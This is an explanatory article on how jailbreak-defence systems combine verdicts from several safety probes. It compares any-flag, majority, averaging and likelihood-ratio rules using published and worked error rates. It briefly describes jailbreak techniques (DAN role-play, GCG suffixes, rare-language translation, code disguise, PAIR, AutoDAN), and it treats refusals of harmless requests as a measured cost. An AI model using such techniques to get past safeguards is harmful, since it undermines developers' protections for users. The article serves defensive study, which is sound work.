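# Any-flag refusal versus majority voting across several safety probes in jailbreak defence

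## Several judgments, one decision to refuse

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the word to iPhone owners, who began "jailbreaking" their phones in 2007 to get around Apple's restrictions. A DAN prompt (for "do anything now") tells the model to play a character without rules. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, is a program that searches for a string of near-gibberish that gets the model to comply when placed after a harmful request. Other attackers translate the request into a language in which the model has had little safety training, or present it as code to complete.

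Safety training does not stop every jailbreak, so developers also put checks around the model. A probe is any check that judges whether a request or response is harmful and flags it if so. A system that runs several probes needs a rule for combining their verdicts into one decision to answer or refuse. Under the any-flag rule, the system refuses if at least one probe flags. Under the majority rule, it refuses if more than half do. Any-flag refusal lets fewer attacks through but turns away more harmless requests. The size of this trade-off depends on how accurate the probes are and whether they make the same mistakes.

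### What a defender can ask

The obvious check is whether the request is harmful as written. Some jailbreaks evade it by never stating the harmful aim in any one sentence, so a defender may instead ask what the user is trying to achieve.

A defender can also let the model draft a response and check that, since the attacker writes the request but controls the response only indirectly. *PARDEN, Can You Repeat That?* (Zhang, Zhang and Foerster, 2024) gives another reason to check the response. A model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so once it has begun with "Sure, let me help you", it may continue into text that it would have refused if shown the whole response. A check on the finished draft covers the whole response, but it can't start until the draft is complete.

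The defender can also alter the request and see how the model responds. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that GCG's strings are brittle. For some kinds of random change, altering a tenth of the characters in the string brought the attack's success rate below 1%. Random typos do less against a jailbreak in fluent prose, so *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) uses rewordings that keep the meaning.

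### Three kinds of probe

In a self-assessment, a language model judges either a request made to it or its own response. *SELFDEFEND* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) runs two copies of a model side by side. One answers the user while the other only inspects the request, and the system holds the answer back until the inspecting copy outputs "No", meaning it found no problem. The inspecting prompt has two versions. The direct prompt tells the model to identify any part of the text that might violate its safety policies or have "jailbreak intentions". The intent prompt tells it to summarise the request's true intent in one sentence and then judge the summary.

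The wording of the inspection prompt mattered a great deal. Against AutoDAN, which uses a genetic algorithm to evolve readable jailbreak prompts, GPT-3.5 failed to refuse 90% of attacks when answering normally. As an inspector, it missed 96% with the direct prompt and 35% with the intent prompt. GPT-4 did better with the direct prompt on most attacks. A model's assessment of a request therefore depends on the question it is asked as well as on the model.

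Since the answering copy can still refuse a request itself, the user of SelfDefend gets an answer only if neither copy objects. This is already an any-flag rule over two judgments by one model. PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, got past GPT-4's answering copy 33% of the time, its inspecting copy (with the direct prompt) 11% of the time, and both 10% of the time, so the answering copy added almost no protection. Harmful requests in Bengali got past the answering copy 7.6% of the time and the inspecting copy 14.2% of the time, but past both only 1.2% of the time. The second copy helped more here because the two copies' errors were less correlated than under PAIR. With SelfDefend, the share of 805 ordinary prompts that GPT-4 answered fell from 97.3% to 94.6%.

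A model can recognise a jailbreak as harmful when asked to judge it, yet fail to handle it safely when asked to answer it. Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in *Why Not Act on What You Know?*. They took 500 jailbreaks made by ReNeLLM, a method that rewrites a harmful request and nests it in a task such as filling in a table, and had five open models both judge and answer them. Qwen2.5-72B recognised all 500 as harmful but handled only 21% of them safely. Llama-3.1-70B recognised 92% and handled 35% safely. A major limitation is that every prompt in the set was harmful, so a model that called everything harmful would also have scored 100% on recognition.

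Their defence, SAGE (Self-Aware Guard Enhancement), gives some reassurance on that point. It puts the instructions for judging a request and for acting on that judgment in a single prompt. On the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, it cut the average success rate of attacks from 67% to 1%, while the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, fell only from 72% to 71%. Exam questions are easy to recognise as harmless, though. Even so, another self-assessment in the same comparison, which asked Gemma 2 whether its own drafted response described harmful behaviour, lowered that model's MMLU score from 69% to 50%. Ding and colleagues suspect that the check mistook harmless material for harmful.

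A guard model is a separate model trained to classify requests or responses as harmful or harmless. Meta's Llama Guard series is the standard example. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama Guard 4 and found that 8.8% of attacks still succeeded and 5.3% of harmless requests were refused, averaged over the paper's benchmarks. A guard model works independently of the answering model's judgment, but it depends on its training examples and may lag behind new styles of attack.

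An activation probe reads the answering model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text. Ding and colleagues built something close to one. They recorded the final layer's activations at the last token of each prompt, compressed them to two dimensions, and used logistic regression to draw a line between 100 harmless prompts and 100 plainly harmful ones. The line separated the two groups well. Jailbreaks moved a harmful request towards the harmless side, and adding an instruction to judge the request moved it back. They offered this as an explanation of the gap and did not deploy it as a detector, but a detector could flag whatever falls on the harmful side of the line. Their result also suggests that an activation probe that reads the model while it is answering may miss a jailbreak for the same reason that the model complies with it.

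### Two errors and a family of rules

A defence's miss rate is the share of harmful requests that it lets through, and its false-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Each rate covers only one of these classes, so neither depends on how common attacks are.

Any-flag refusal and majority voting are both *k*-of-*n* rules, which refuse if at least *k* of *n* probes flag. Any-flag sets *k* = 1. Majority voting requires more than half the probes to flag, so *k* = 2 for three probes and *k* = 3 for five. The unanimous rule refuses only if every probe flags, so *k* = *n*, which is the same as majority voting when there are two probes. Raising *k* can turn a refusal into an answer but never an answer into a refusal, so it cannot raise the false-refusal rate or lower the miss rate, whatever the probes are and however they depend on one another.

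Ding and colleagues' figures for the small Llama-3.1-8B show how much the any-flag and unanimous rules can differ. The model's verdict as an inspector and its refusal as an assistant can be treated as two flags. Of the 500 jailbreaks, 40.2% raised both flags, 26.4% raised only the verdict, 12.6% raised only the refusal, and 20.8% raised neither. An any-flag rule would therefore have missed 20.8% of the attacks, and a unanimous rule would have missed 59.8%.

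DoubtProbe measured both the harmful requests that a defence misses and the harmless ones that it wrongly blocks. It blocks a request if either of two checks flags it. In the first check, a language model turns the request into a structured outline, rebuilds the request from the outline alone, and looks for anything lost. In the second, a model judges the original request directly.

| Check in DoubtProbe | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
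|---|---|---|
| Outline-and-rebuild only | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| Direct judgment only | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| Refuse if either flags | 3.3% | 1.9% |

That is a good trade-off, largely because the two checks have different strengths. The outline check caught nearly all attacks disguised as code but did badly against PAIR, while the direct judgment did the opposite. Another pair of probes may not complement each other as well.

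A defence's operating point is the pair of error rates it has at one setting. Many probes give a score, and the designer picks the threshold at which a score becomes a flag, so one probe has a range of possible operating points. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows this range by plotting the detection rate, which is one minus the miss rate, against the false-refusal rate as the threshold changes.

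PARDEN shows how this works with a single probe. Zhang and colleagues ask the model to repeat its own drafted response, because a model will usually repeat a harmless draft almost word for word and refuse to repeat a harmful one. They score the similarity between the draft and the repetition, and flag the draft if the score falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold catches more harmful drafts but also flags more harmless ones, which moves the probe along the same curve. Changing what the model is asked to do can improve the whole curve. With the threshold set to catch 90% of harmful outputs from Llama 2 7B, asking the model whether the text was harmful falsely flagged 24.8% of harmless outputs, while asking it to repeat the text falsely flagged 2.0%.

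Three yes-or-no probes under a *k*-of-*n* rule likewise offer three operating points, one for each *k*. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical theorem of statistics, determines which combinations of verdicts should trigger a refusal, given a limit on false refusals.

A "conservative" defence here means one that is quick to refuse, so any-flag is the conservative rule. The jailbreak literature uses the word this way, and Robey and colleagues give the extreme case of a system that never outputs anything. Engineers who combine sensors sometimes use it for the opposite rule, which declares a target only when every sensor agrees.

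### Both rules in the defences of 2023

Any-flag refusal and majority voting both appeared early in jailbreak defence, within weeks of each other, and were first applied to many versions of a single prompt.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) uses the any-flag rule. Its procedure, erase-and-check, deletes the last token of a prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a limit *d*. It runs a safety filter on the original prompt and every shortened version, and labels the prompt harmful if the filter flags any of them. This gives a guarantee against attacks that append at most *d* tokens to a harmful prompt. One of the checked versions is then the harmful prompt alone, so if the filter flags that version, the attack fails whatever the attacker appended. With Llama 2 as the filter, the guarantee covered 92% of 520 harmful prompts.

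The same rule gives the filter many chances to wrongly flag a harmless prompt. Zhang and colleagues give the example of "how to make a bomb sandwich", which looks harmful once the last word is erased. Kumar and colleagues had anticipated this problem and instructed Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" to anything short, incomplete or unclear. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, their procedure still labelled 97% of harmless prompts correctly. Accuracy fell faster when it also erased stretches from the middle, which produces far more versions to check.

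They then worked out what a majority vote over the same shortened versions could guarantee. Each token the attacker appends adds one version that still contains some of the gibberish, and in the worst case the filter passes all of these. If the filter flags *s* versions of the clean prompt, a majority vote can be certain to withstand at most min(*s* − 1, ⌊*d*/2⌋) added tokens. For *d* = 20, that is ten tokens at best, whereas any-flag refusal covers all twenty.

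SmoothLLM, Robey and colleagues' defence, uses majority voting. It makes several copies of the prompt, changes a few per cent of the characters in each at random, and sends every copy to the model. It then checks whether each response is objectionable, takes a majority vote, and returns one of the responses on the winning side. The votes come from the model's own responses, whereas erase-and-check combines a filter's verdicts on shortened copies of the prompt. With more than six copies and random character swaps, GCG's success rate against the open model Vicuna fell from 98% to below 1%. Robey and colleagues also tried a threshold at which a single unobjectionable response decides the vote, which is equivalent to any-flag counting.

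SmoothLLM takes a majority vote, but it still performed worse on harmless requests. In the original experiments, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with 20 copies and 5% of characters changed. When Yin and colleagues retested the method on a newer model in 2026, it refused 96.4% of harmless requests. The first figure measures correct answers and the second measures refusals, but that difference alone can't explain such a high refusal rate. The likely cause is that the changes garbled the requests. Robey and colleagues had noticed that heavily altered copies often got the reply that the question was a string of unrelated words. If the changes spoil most of the copies, most of the votes are wrong, and so is the majority decision.

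### Four requests under three rules

Neither history shows which rule is better for a few distinct probes. The table below illustrates the problem with invented verdicts from three probes. One checks the request's intent, one checks the drafted response, and one checks an altered copy of the request. A dash means no flag.

| Request | Intent | Draft | Altered copy | Any-flag | Majority | Unanimous |
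|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, stated plainly | flag | flag | flag | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Harmful, inside a role-play | flag | flag | – | refuse | refuse | answer (miss) |
| Harmful, disguised as code to complete | – | flag | – | refuse | answer (miss) | answer (miss) |
| Harmless: how to make a bomb sandwich | – | – | flag | refuse (false refusal) | answer | answer |

The last two rows are the hard cases because each request draws exactly one flag, but the code-completion request is an attack and the sandwich request is harmless. A rule that only counts flags has to treat them alike, so it either refuses the harmless request or complies with the attack. Telling them apart requires information that the count leaves out, such as which probe flagged the request and how often that probe flags harmless requests.

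## Working out the errors of each rule

A yes-or-no probe catches a share *c* of attacks and falsely flags a share *f* of harmless requests. The error rates of a whole system also depend on how often the probes' mistakes coincide. All the calculations below assume conditional independence, meaning that within each class of requests, harmful or harmless, one probe's verdict does not help to predict another's.

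Probes' errors are sometimes nearly independent. If SelfDefend's two copies of GPT-4 had failed independently on harmful requests in Bengali, 7.6% × 14.2% = 1.1% of those requests would have got past both, and the measured figure was 1.2%. Against PAIR, independent failures would have given 33% × 11% = 3.6%, but the measured figure was 10%. When probes tend to miss the same attacks, the any-flag miss rates worked out here are too low, sometimes by a factor of about three.

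### The formulas

Under the any-flag rule, the system answers a harmless request only if none of the *n* probes flags it. Each probe leaves it alone with probability 1 − *f*, and independent probabilities multiply, so all *n* leave it alone with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The system misses an attack only if every probe misses it. Hence:

- false-refusal rate = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ
- miss rate = (1 − *c*)ⁿ

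*Average Error Probability in Wireless Sensor Networks with Imperfect Sensing and Communication* (2015) explains that when any one sensor can raise the alarm, a single wrong sensor is enough to cause a false alarm, but a miss requires every sensor to be wrong. Under any-flag refusal, each extra probe therefore lowers the miss rate and raises the false-refusal rate.

When *f* is small, the false-refusal rate is close to *n* × *f*, and it can't exceed that even if the probes are dependent. With *f* at 5%, ten independent probes refuse 40% of harmless requests and fourteen refuse just over half. In *ConceptGuard* (2025), blocking a prompt when any one of 134 internal features of a model fired caught 92.8% of unsafe prompts but also blocked 91.2% of safe ones. If the features were independent, each would need to fire on only 1.8% of safe prompts to block that many.

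For a general *k*-of-*n* rule, the number of flags matters. The probability that a particular set of *j* probes flags a harmless request while the others do not is *f*ʲ(1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻ʲ. There are C(*n*, *j*) such sets, where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* things out of *n*. Adding up every count that leads to a refusal gives the binomial formula, which Kallas (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks*, states for sensors that vote independently:

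- false-refusal rate = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *f*ʲ(1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *k* to *n*
- miss rate = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *c*ʲ(1 − *c*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = 0 to *k* − 1

For a majority of three probes, *k* = 2 and the false-refusal rate is 3*f*²(1 − *f*) + *f*³, or 3*f*² − 2*f*³. A false refusal and a missed jailbreak each require at least two probes to be wrong.

The binomial formula requires every probe to have the same error rates. When the rates differ, one has to multiply the individual probabilities for each set of probes and add the results, as Rhim and Goyal do in *Distributed Hypothesis Testing with Social Learning and Symmetric Fusion* (2014). For two probes under the any-flag rule, the false-refusal rate is *f*₁ + (1 − *f*₁)*f*₂, because either the first probe flags the request, or it doesn't and the second does.

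The difference between the rules is larger when the probes have unequal error rates. Suppose two probes falsely flag 2% of harmless requests each and a third flags 20%. Any-flag refuses 1 − 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.80 = 23.2% of them, nearly all because of the noisy probe. A majority vote refuses only 0.8%, because a false flag from the noisy probe leads to a refusal only when another probe also flags the request. An any-flag system always refuses at least as many harmless requests as its worst probe flags.

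### Three probes, then five

Suppose three probes each catch 80% of attacks and falsely flag 5% of harmless requests. These figures are slightly optimistic for current guard models. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) tested fifteen of them on one benchmark. On one of its test sets, Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter Nemotron guard caught 74% of harmful items and falsely flagged 4% of harmless ones, and Llama Guard 3 8B caught 57% and falsely flagged 2%.

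The binomial formula gives the chance of each number of flags:

| Number of flags | Harmless requests | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95³ = 85.74% | 0.2³ = 0.8% |
| 1 | 3 × 0.05 × 0.95² = 13.54% | 3 × 0.8 × 0.2² = 9.6% |
| 2 | 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 = 0.71% | 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4% |
| 3 | 0.05³ = 0.01% | 0.8³ = 51.2% |

Any-flag refuses every request below the top row. It falsely refuses 14.3% of harmless requests and misses 0.8% of attacks. Majority voting refuses only requests in the bottom two rows, so it falsely refuses 0.7% of harmless requests and misses 0.8% + 9.6% = 10.4% of attacks. The unanimous rule almost never refuses a harmless request, but it misses 48.8% of attacks.

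Any-flag and majority voting disagree only about requests with exactly one flag. Switching from majority voting to any-flag catches another 9.6% of attacks and refuses another 13.5% of harmless requests. Harmless requests usually far outnumber attacks, so the second percentage represents many more requests. If 100 of every 100,000 requests are attacks, majority voting lets about 10 attacks through and refuses about 720 harmless requests, while any-flag lets about one attack through and refuses about 14,250 harmless requests. Any-flag therefore refuses around 1,400 more harmless requests for each additional attack it stops.

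Whether that is worth accepting depends on how bad each error is. Rhim and Goyal score a rule by its average harm, multiplying the harm of each type of error by how often it happens and adding the two results. By that measure, any-flag refusal beats majority voting here only if a miss is more than about 1,400 times as harmful as a false alarm. If one request in ten is an attack, that threshold falls to about 13. The operators of a general chatbot and of a service that attackers constantly target could therefore reasonably choose different rules for the same probes.

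Five probes of the same quality allow five rules:

| Refuse if at least | False-refusal rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 flags (any-flag) | 22.6% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 flag | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 flag (majority) | 0.12% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 flag | 0.003% | 26.3% |
| 5 of 5 flag (unanimous) | 0.00003% | 67.2% |

Going from three probes to five lowers both of the majority rule's error rates. Under any-flag, it reduces an already low miss rate but raises the false refusal rate by eight percentage points. The 2-of-5 rule is probably the most useful in the table, though a designer who considers only any-flag and majority voting would overlook it. It has fewer false refusals and slightly fewer misses than any-flag with three probes, and it misses far fewer attacks than a majority of five.

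Split verdicts are normal even when such a panel works well. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often independent advisers of equal accuracy divide with at least two on each side. By their formula, five independent probes that each catch 80% of attacks would split this way on 25.6% of attacks. They treat this as a baseline, because real panels may agree more often than independent ones would.

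### When most probes miss the attack

Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, assumes independent voters who each have the same chance of being right. If that chance is above one half, a majority is more reliable than a single voter, and adding voters makes it more reliable still. If the chance is below one half, both effects reverse, which is a well-known weakness of majority voting.

If each probe catches a fraction *c* of attacks, a majority of three catches 3*c*² − 2*c*³. Subtracting *c* gives *c*(1 − *c*)(2*c* − 1), so the majority catches more attacks than a single probe when *c* is above one half and fewer when it is below. For example, if each probe catches 40% of attacks, a majority of three catches 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 35.2%, and a majority of five catches 31.7%. Any-flag with three probes catches 1 − 0.6³ = 78.4%.

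Real probes can be this weak. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*'s benchmark run, Llama Guard 3 8B caught 42% of the attack prompts in a test set called S-Eval, and the newer Llama Guard 4 caught 45%. These figures are averages, but the theorem concerns the chance of catching a given request. A guard that catches 42% overall may catch nearly every attack of one style and almost none of another. Three guards trained on similar examples might also fail on the same styles, which would violate the independence assumption.

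The theorem applies to harmless requests too, with the opposite result. Each probe classifies 95% of them correctly, well above one half, so majority voting cuts the false-refusal rate from 5% to 0.7%. The three weak probes catch slightly fewer attacks under a majority vote than one probe would alone. Any-flag refusal catches 78% of attacks and refuses 14.3% of harmless requests. These figures alone are not enough to decide which rule makes better use of the probes.

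### Comparing the rules at the same false-refusal rate

Both examples kept each probe's threshold fixed and changed only the rule for counting flags, so they compared a strict system with a lenient one. If a majority vote refuses only 0.7% of harmless requests and the designer would accept more, they can lower the probes' thresholds to catch more attacks, or raise them if any-flag refuses too many. Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026) make the same point about sensors in *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks*: counting votes is trivial, but choosing the count needed to meet a given false-alarm limit still takes statistical information or validation data.

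Published results on real detectors raise the same difficulty. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 benign prompts (1.8%), while JBShield rejected one and GradSafe rejected three. Llama Guard also stopped more attacks, and the paper attributes the other two detectors' low rates to more permissive detection rules, not to better detection. Finding out which system best separates attacks from harmless requests requires setting them all to the same false-refusal rate and then comparing how many attacks they catch.

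Suppose every system is allowed to refuse 1% of harmless requests, a little over half Llama Guard's rate on those prompts. Moving the thresholds requires probes that give scores, so suppose there are three, each with a Gaussian (bell-curve) score. On harmless requests, each score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An attack raises each score's mean by 2 and leaves the spread unchanged. The scores remain conditionally independent, meaning each has its own random noise.

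Q(*t*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies above *t*. A probe with threshold *t* falsely flags *f* = Q(*t*) of harmless requests and catches *c* = Q(*t* − 2) of attacks. *IR-UWB Detection and Fusion Strategies using Multiple Detector Types* (Yajnanarayana, Dwivedi and Händel, 2015) uses the same relation for one of its radio-pulse detectors, with a shift that depends on signal strength. With the shift of 2 used here, a single probe catches 64% of attacks when it falsely flags 5% of harmless requests, and 37% when it falsely flags 1%.

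Any-flag has to share the 1% budget among three probes:

1. Solving 1 − (1 − *f*)³ = 0.01 gives *f* = 0.334%.
2. A bell curve has 0.334% of its area above *t* = 2.71, so that is each probe's threshold.
3. Each probe then catches Q(2.71 − 2) = Q(0.71) = 23.8% of attacks.
4. At least one probe catches 1 − (1 − 0.238)³ = 55.8%.

Majority voting can use much lower thresholds, because a single false flag does no harm:

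1. Solving 3*f*² − 2*f*³ = 0.01 gives *f* = 5.89%.
2. The matching threshold is *t* = 1.56.
3. Each probe catches Q(1.56 − 2) = Q(−0.44) = 66.9% of attacks.
4. At least two probes catch 3 × 0.669² − 2 × 0.669³ = 74.3%.

Score averaging takes the mean of the three scores and applies one threshold. On harmless requests the mean has a standard deviation of 1/√3 = 0.577, because independent errors partly cancel. A bell curve has 1% of its area more than 2.326 standard deviations above its centre, so a threshold of 2.326 × 0.577 = 1.343 flags 1% of harmless requests. On attacks the mean is centred on 2, which is 1.138 standard deviations above the threshold, so 87.2% of attacks exceed it.

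| Rule, with 1% of harmless requests refused | Threshold | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| One probe alone | 2.33 | 37% |
| Any-flag | 2.71 on each score | 56% |
| Unanimous | 0.79 on each score | 70% |
| Majority | 1.56 on each score | 74% |
| Score averaging | 1.34 on the mean | 87% |

This reverses the earlier ranking. Any-flag missed the fewest attacks when the thresholds were fixed, but now it misses the most of any rule that combines the three probes. Even a unanimity rule catches more attacks once each probe's threshold is loose enough. Much of any-flag's apparent advantage came from refusing more often.

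The weak probes from the Condorcet example give a similar result. In the Gaussian model, a probe that catches 40% of attacks while falsely flagging 5% of harmless requests has a shift of 1.39. With three such probes and a 1% budget, any-flag catches 25% of attacks, majority voting 40% and score averaging 53%. Catching fewer than half of attacks at one threshold therefore isn't by itself a reason to avoid voting, because the threshold may just be too high for a vote.

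Averaging does best because it keeps information that the other rules discard. If three probes each score a request at 1.5, just below the majority threshold, none of them raises a flag. Score averaging still refuses the request because the mean is above 1.34. Three moderately high scores are good evidence of an attack when the noise in each is independent, because harmless requests seldom produce all three by chance. Abdelkader and colleagues describe the same loss of information in sensor networks, where turning an observation into a yes or no discards part of what the sensor measured.

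No other way of combining these scores would do better than 87%. *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* (Heard and Rubin-Delanchy, 2017) shows that when independent Gaussian measurements all shift by the same amount, a threshold on their sum is the most powerful test. With a fixed number of probes, the sum and the mean give the same decisions. This result requires every score to shift equally, but a jailbreak may raise only one of them.

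### When each attack raises only one score

Suppose one of the three probes responds to requests disguised as code, one to role-play and one to requests in rare languages. Each attack uses one of these disguises and raises the matching probe's score by 3, while the other two scores are distributed as they would be for a harmless request. The scores for harmless requests have not changed, so the thresholds stay the same.

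Under any-flag refusal, the matching probe catches Q(2.71 − 3) = Q(−0.29) = 61.3% of attacks. The other two probes each have a 0.33% chance of flagging an attack by accident, which raises the total caught to 61.6%.

Under majority voting, the matching probe has a lower threshold and flags 92.4% of attacks. But a refusal needs a second flag, which must come from one of the two probes that don't respond to this disguise. At least one of them flags by accident with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0589)² = 11.4%. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a catch rate of 10.6%, and cases where both other probes flag and the matching one doesn't add almost nothing. Improving the matching probe would hardly help, because even if it flagged every attack of this kind, the system would catch only 11.4%.

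Score averaging loses less of the signal but still dilutes it, because a rise of 3 in one score raises the mean of the three by only 1. The threshold of 1.343 is then 0.594 standard deviations above the centre of the attack distribution, so 27.6% of attacks exceed it.

| Rule, with 1% of harmless requests refused | All three scores rise by 2 | One score rises by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Any-flag | 56% | 62% |
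| Majority | 74% | 11% |
| Score averaging | 87% | 28% |

Any-flag is close to the best possible rule for the specialists. *On combinatorial testing problems* (Addario-Berry, Broutin and colleagues, 2009) studies Gaussian scores of which only some subset shifts under attack, with every candidate subset equally likely. It derives the optimal test from the ratio of the scores' probabilities with and without an attack. When exactly one of three scores rises by 3, this test adds e³ˣ for each score *x* and compares the total with a threshold. A score of 2.71 adds about 3,400 to the total and a score of 1 adds about 20, so the highest score nearly always determines the outcome. The any-flag rule likewise refuses when the highest score passes a threshold.

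Heard and Rubin-Delanchy are much less favourable to this kind of rule. They work with p-values, which measure how surprising each result would be if nothing were there, and ask when it is optimal to look only at the smallest. Their proof needs one surprising result and others that are random but constrained to be less surprising than the first. They find this pattern so odd that they call the method "very difficult to justify in practice". But they are objecting to the claim that the method is exactly optimal. In the specialist example, any-flag isn't exactly optimal either, and it performs only slightly worse than the rule that is.

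The two examples differ in the total strength of the signal as well as in how many scores carry it. Keeping the total at 6 separates these effects:

| How the attack raises the scores | Any-flag | Majority | Score averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 and 2 | 56% | 74% | 87% |
| 3, 3 and 0 | 85% | 86% | 87% |
| 6, 0 and 0 | over 99.9% | 11% | 87% |

Score averaging depends only on the total score, so its catch rate stays the same. Any-flag improves as the signal becomes more concentrated. Majority voting does best when two probes respond strongly and fails when only one does. The choice of rule hardly matters in the middle row, so if most attacks strongly trigger two of the three probes, the designer can choose a rule based on cost or simplicity.

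Any-flag therefore suits specialised probes that each detect a different kind of attack. Voting or averaging suits probes that all measure the same evidence with separate noise, such as repeated judgments of one request that differ only through random sampling. The number of probes and their internal workings don't determine which rule is better. Two guard models with different architectures may respond to the same features of a request, while two prompts to one model may detect different attacks. DoubtProbe's two checks had different strengths, so a vote requiring both flags would have missed much of what each check detected.

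The number of probes affects how much worse the wrong rule performs. Suppose each attack raises a single score and the designer wants to catch about half of attacks while refusing 1% of harmless requests. With any-flag, the required rise is about 2.7 for three probes, 3.1 for ten and 3.7 for a hundred. With score averaging, it is 4.0, 7.4 and 23. Every irrelevant score adds noise to the average, whereas any-flag thresholds need to rise only slightly when a probe is added. General bounds by Addario-Berry and colleagues show the same pattern. When one score among *n* is shifted, the shift that guarantees good detection grows roughly as √*n* for averaging and √(log *n*) for the maximum.

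Statisticians have studied this contrast mostly for large numbers of measurements. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (2010) proves that tests which pool all the measurements remain essentially optimal when a signal is only mildly sparse, meaning that a fair number of measurements carry it. Tests based on the maximum are optimal only when very few do. *Asymptotic Independence of the Sum and Maximum of Dependent Random Variables* (2022) describes extreme cases in which the wrong test, whether sum-based or maximum-based, detects a real signal no more often than it raises a false alarm. Three probes are too few for these limits to apply exactly, but the 11% for majority voting among specialists is already a severe loss.

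A designer who doesn't know which kind of attack to expect can split the allowed false-refusal rate between any-flag and averaging. *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals* (2020) proposes a hybrid of a maximum test and a pooled one, which performs well in simulations whether few or many measurements carry the signal. With three probes, a simple version refuses a request if any score exceeds 2.93 or the mean exceeds 1.49. Each condition alone refuses 0.5% of harmless requests, so together they refuse at most 1%. This version catches at least 81% of attacks that raise all three scores by 2, compared with 87% for averaging, and at least 53% of attacks that raise one score by 3, compared with 62% for any-flag.

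## Choosing the rule for a fixed false-refusal budget

Once every probe has a fixed threshold, each request produces a pattern of flags, and a rule is a list of the patterns to refuse. Three probes can produce eight patterns, and a rule can refuse or answer each one, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, including any-flag refusal and majority voting. The operator wants the rule that catches the most attacks without exceeding the false-refusal budget, which is the maximum share of harmless requests that the system may refuse.

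Neyman and Pearson (1933) solved this problem for statistical tests in general in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. Under their solution, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the system ranks the patterns of flags by likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a pattern is for harmful requests than for harmless ones. It refuses requests with the highest-ranked patterns, adding patterns in order until false refusals reach the budget.

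### Why the ranking works

Refusing a pattern of flags blocks the share of attacks that show it, but also refuses the share of harmless requests that show it. The likelihood ratio is the first share divided by the second. To block the most attacks within a fixed false-refusal budget, a defence should refuse patterns in descending order of this ratio until the budget is used up. If always refusing the last pattern would exceed the budget, the defence can refuse it at random, just often enough to use what remains.

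To prove it, let *a* be the share of attacks that show a pattern and *b* the share of harmless requests that do. Let *t* be the likelihood ratio *a*/*b* of the pattern at which the budget runs out. The ranked rule refuses a pattern with probability *x*, which is 1 if the pattern's ratio is above *t*, 0 if it is below *t*, and the fraction that uses up the remaining budget if it equals *t*. Any other rule within the budget refuses the same pattern with probability *y*.

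1. For each pattern, compute (*x* − *y*)(*a* − *tb*).
2. If the pattern's ratio is above *t*, then *x* = 1 and neither factor is negative. If it is below *t*, then *x* = 0 and neither factor is positive. If it equals *t*, the second factor is zero. The product is therefore never negative.
3. Add the products over all patterns. The total equals the ranked rule's lead in detection rate, minus *t* times its excess in false-refusal rate, and it can't be negative either.
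4. The ranked rule spends the whole budget and the rival spends no more than that, so the excess is zero or positive. The lead in detection must then be zero or positive too.

The proof doesn't assume that the probes err independently. It uses only *a* and *b* for each pattern, which can sometimes be calculated from published results. In DoubtProbe's tests, 6.0% of attacks succeeded against the direct judgment alone and 3.3% against both checks together, so the outline check stopped 2.7% that the direct judgment missed. The outline check was also the only one to flag 0.6% of harmless requests (1.9% − 1.3%), so a flag from it alone has a likelihood ratio of about 4.5. The same subtraction for the direct judgment gives 7.5% and 0.3%, a ratio of about 25, though this is rough because 0.3% is a small difference between rounded figures. If the budget had room for only one of these two patterns,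 the designer should refuse requests that only the direct judgment flags.

### Three equal probes

In the earlier example, each probe independently catches 80% of attacks and falsely flags 5% of harmless requests. A probe is therefore 0.80/0.05 = 16 times as likely to flag an attack as a harmless request, and 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, times as likely to leave it unflagged. Multiplying the factors for all the probes gives the likelihood ratio for any pattern of flags.

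| Flags | Number of patterns | Harmless requests showing each | Attacks showing each | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.0125% | 51.2% | 4,096 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.24% | 12.8% | 54 |
| 1 | 3 | 4.5% | 3.2% | 0.71 |
| 0 | 1 | 85.7% | 0.8% | 0.009 |

With a false-refusal budget of 1%, the system first refuses requests with three flags, then those with two. This is majority voting, and it refuses 0.725% of harmless requests. The remaining 0.275% of the budget isn't enough to refuse every request with one flag, since 13.5% of harmless requests have exactly one. The system can refuse a random 2% of one-flag requests, which raises the catch rate from 89.6% to 89.8%.

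Majority voting is therefore the best possible rule for a false-refusal budget of 0.725%, and any-flag is the best for 14.3%. None of the other 254 rules catches more attacks at either budget. For budgets in between, the best rule is a mixture of the two.

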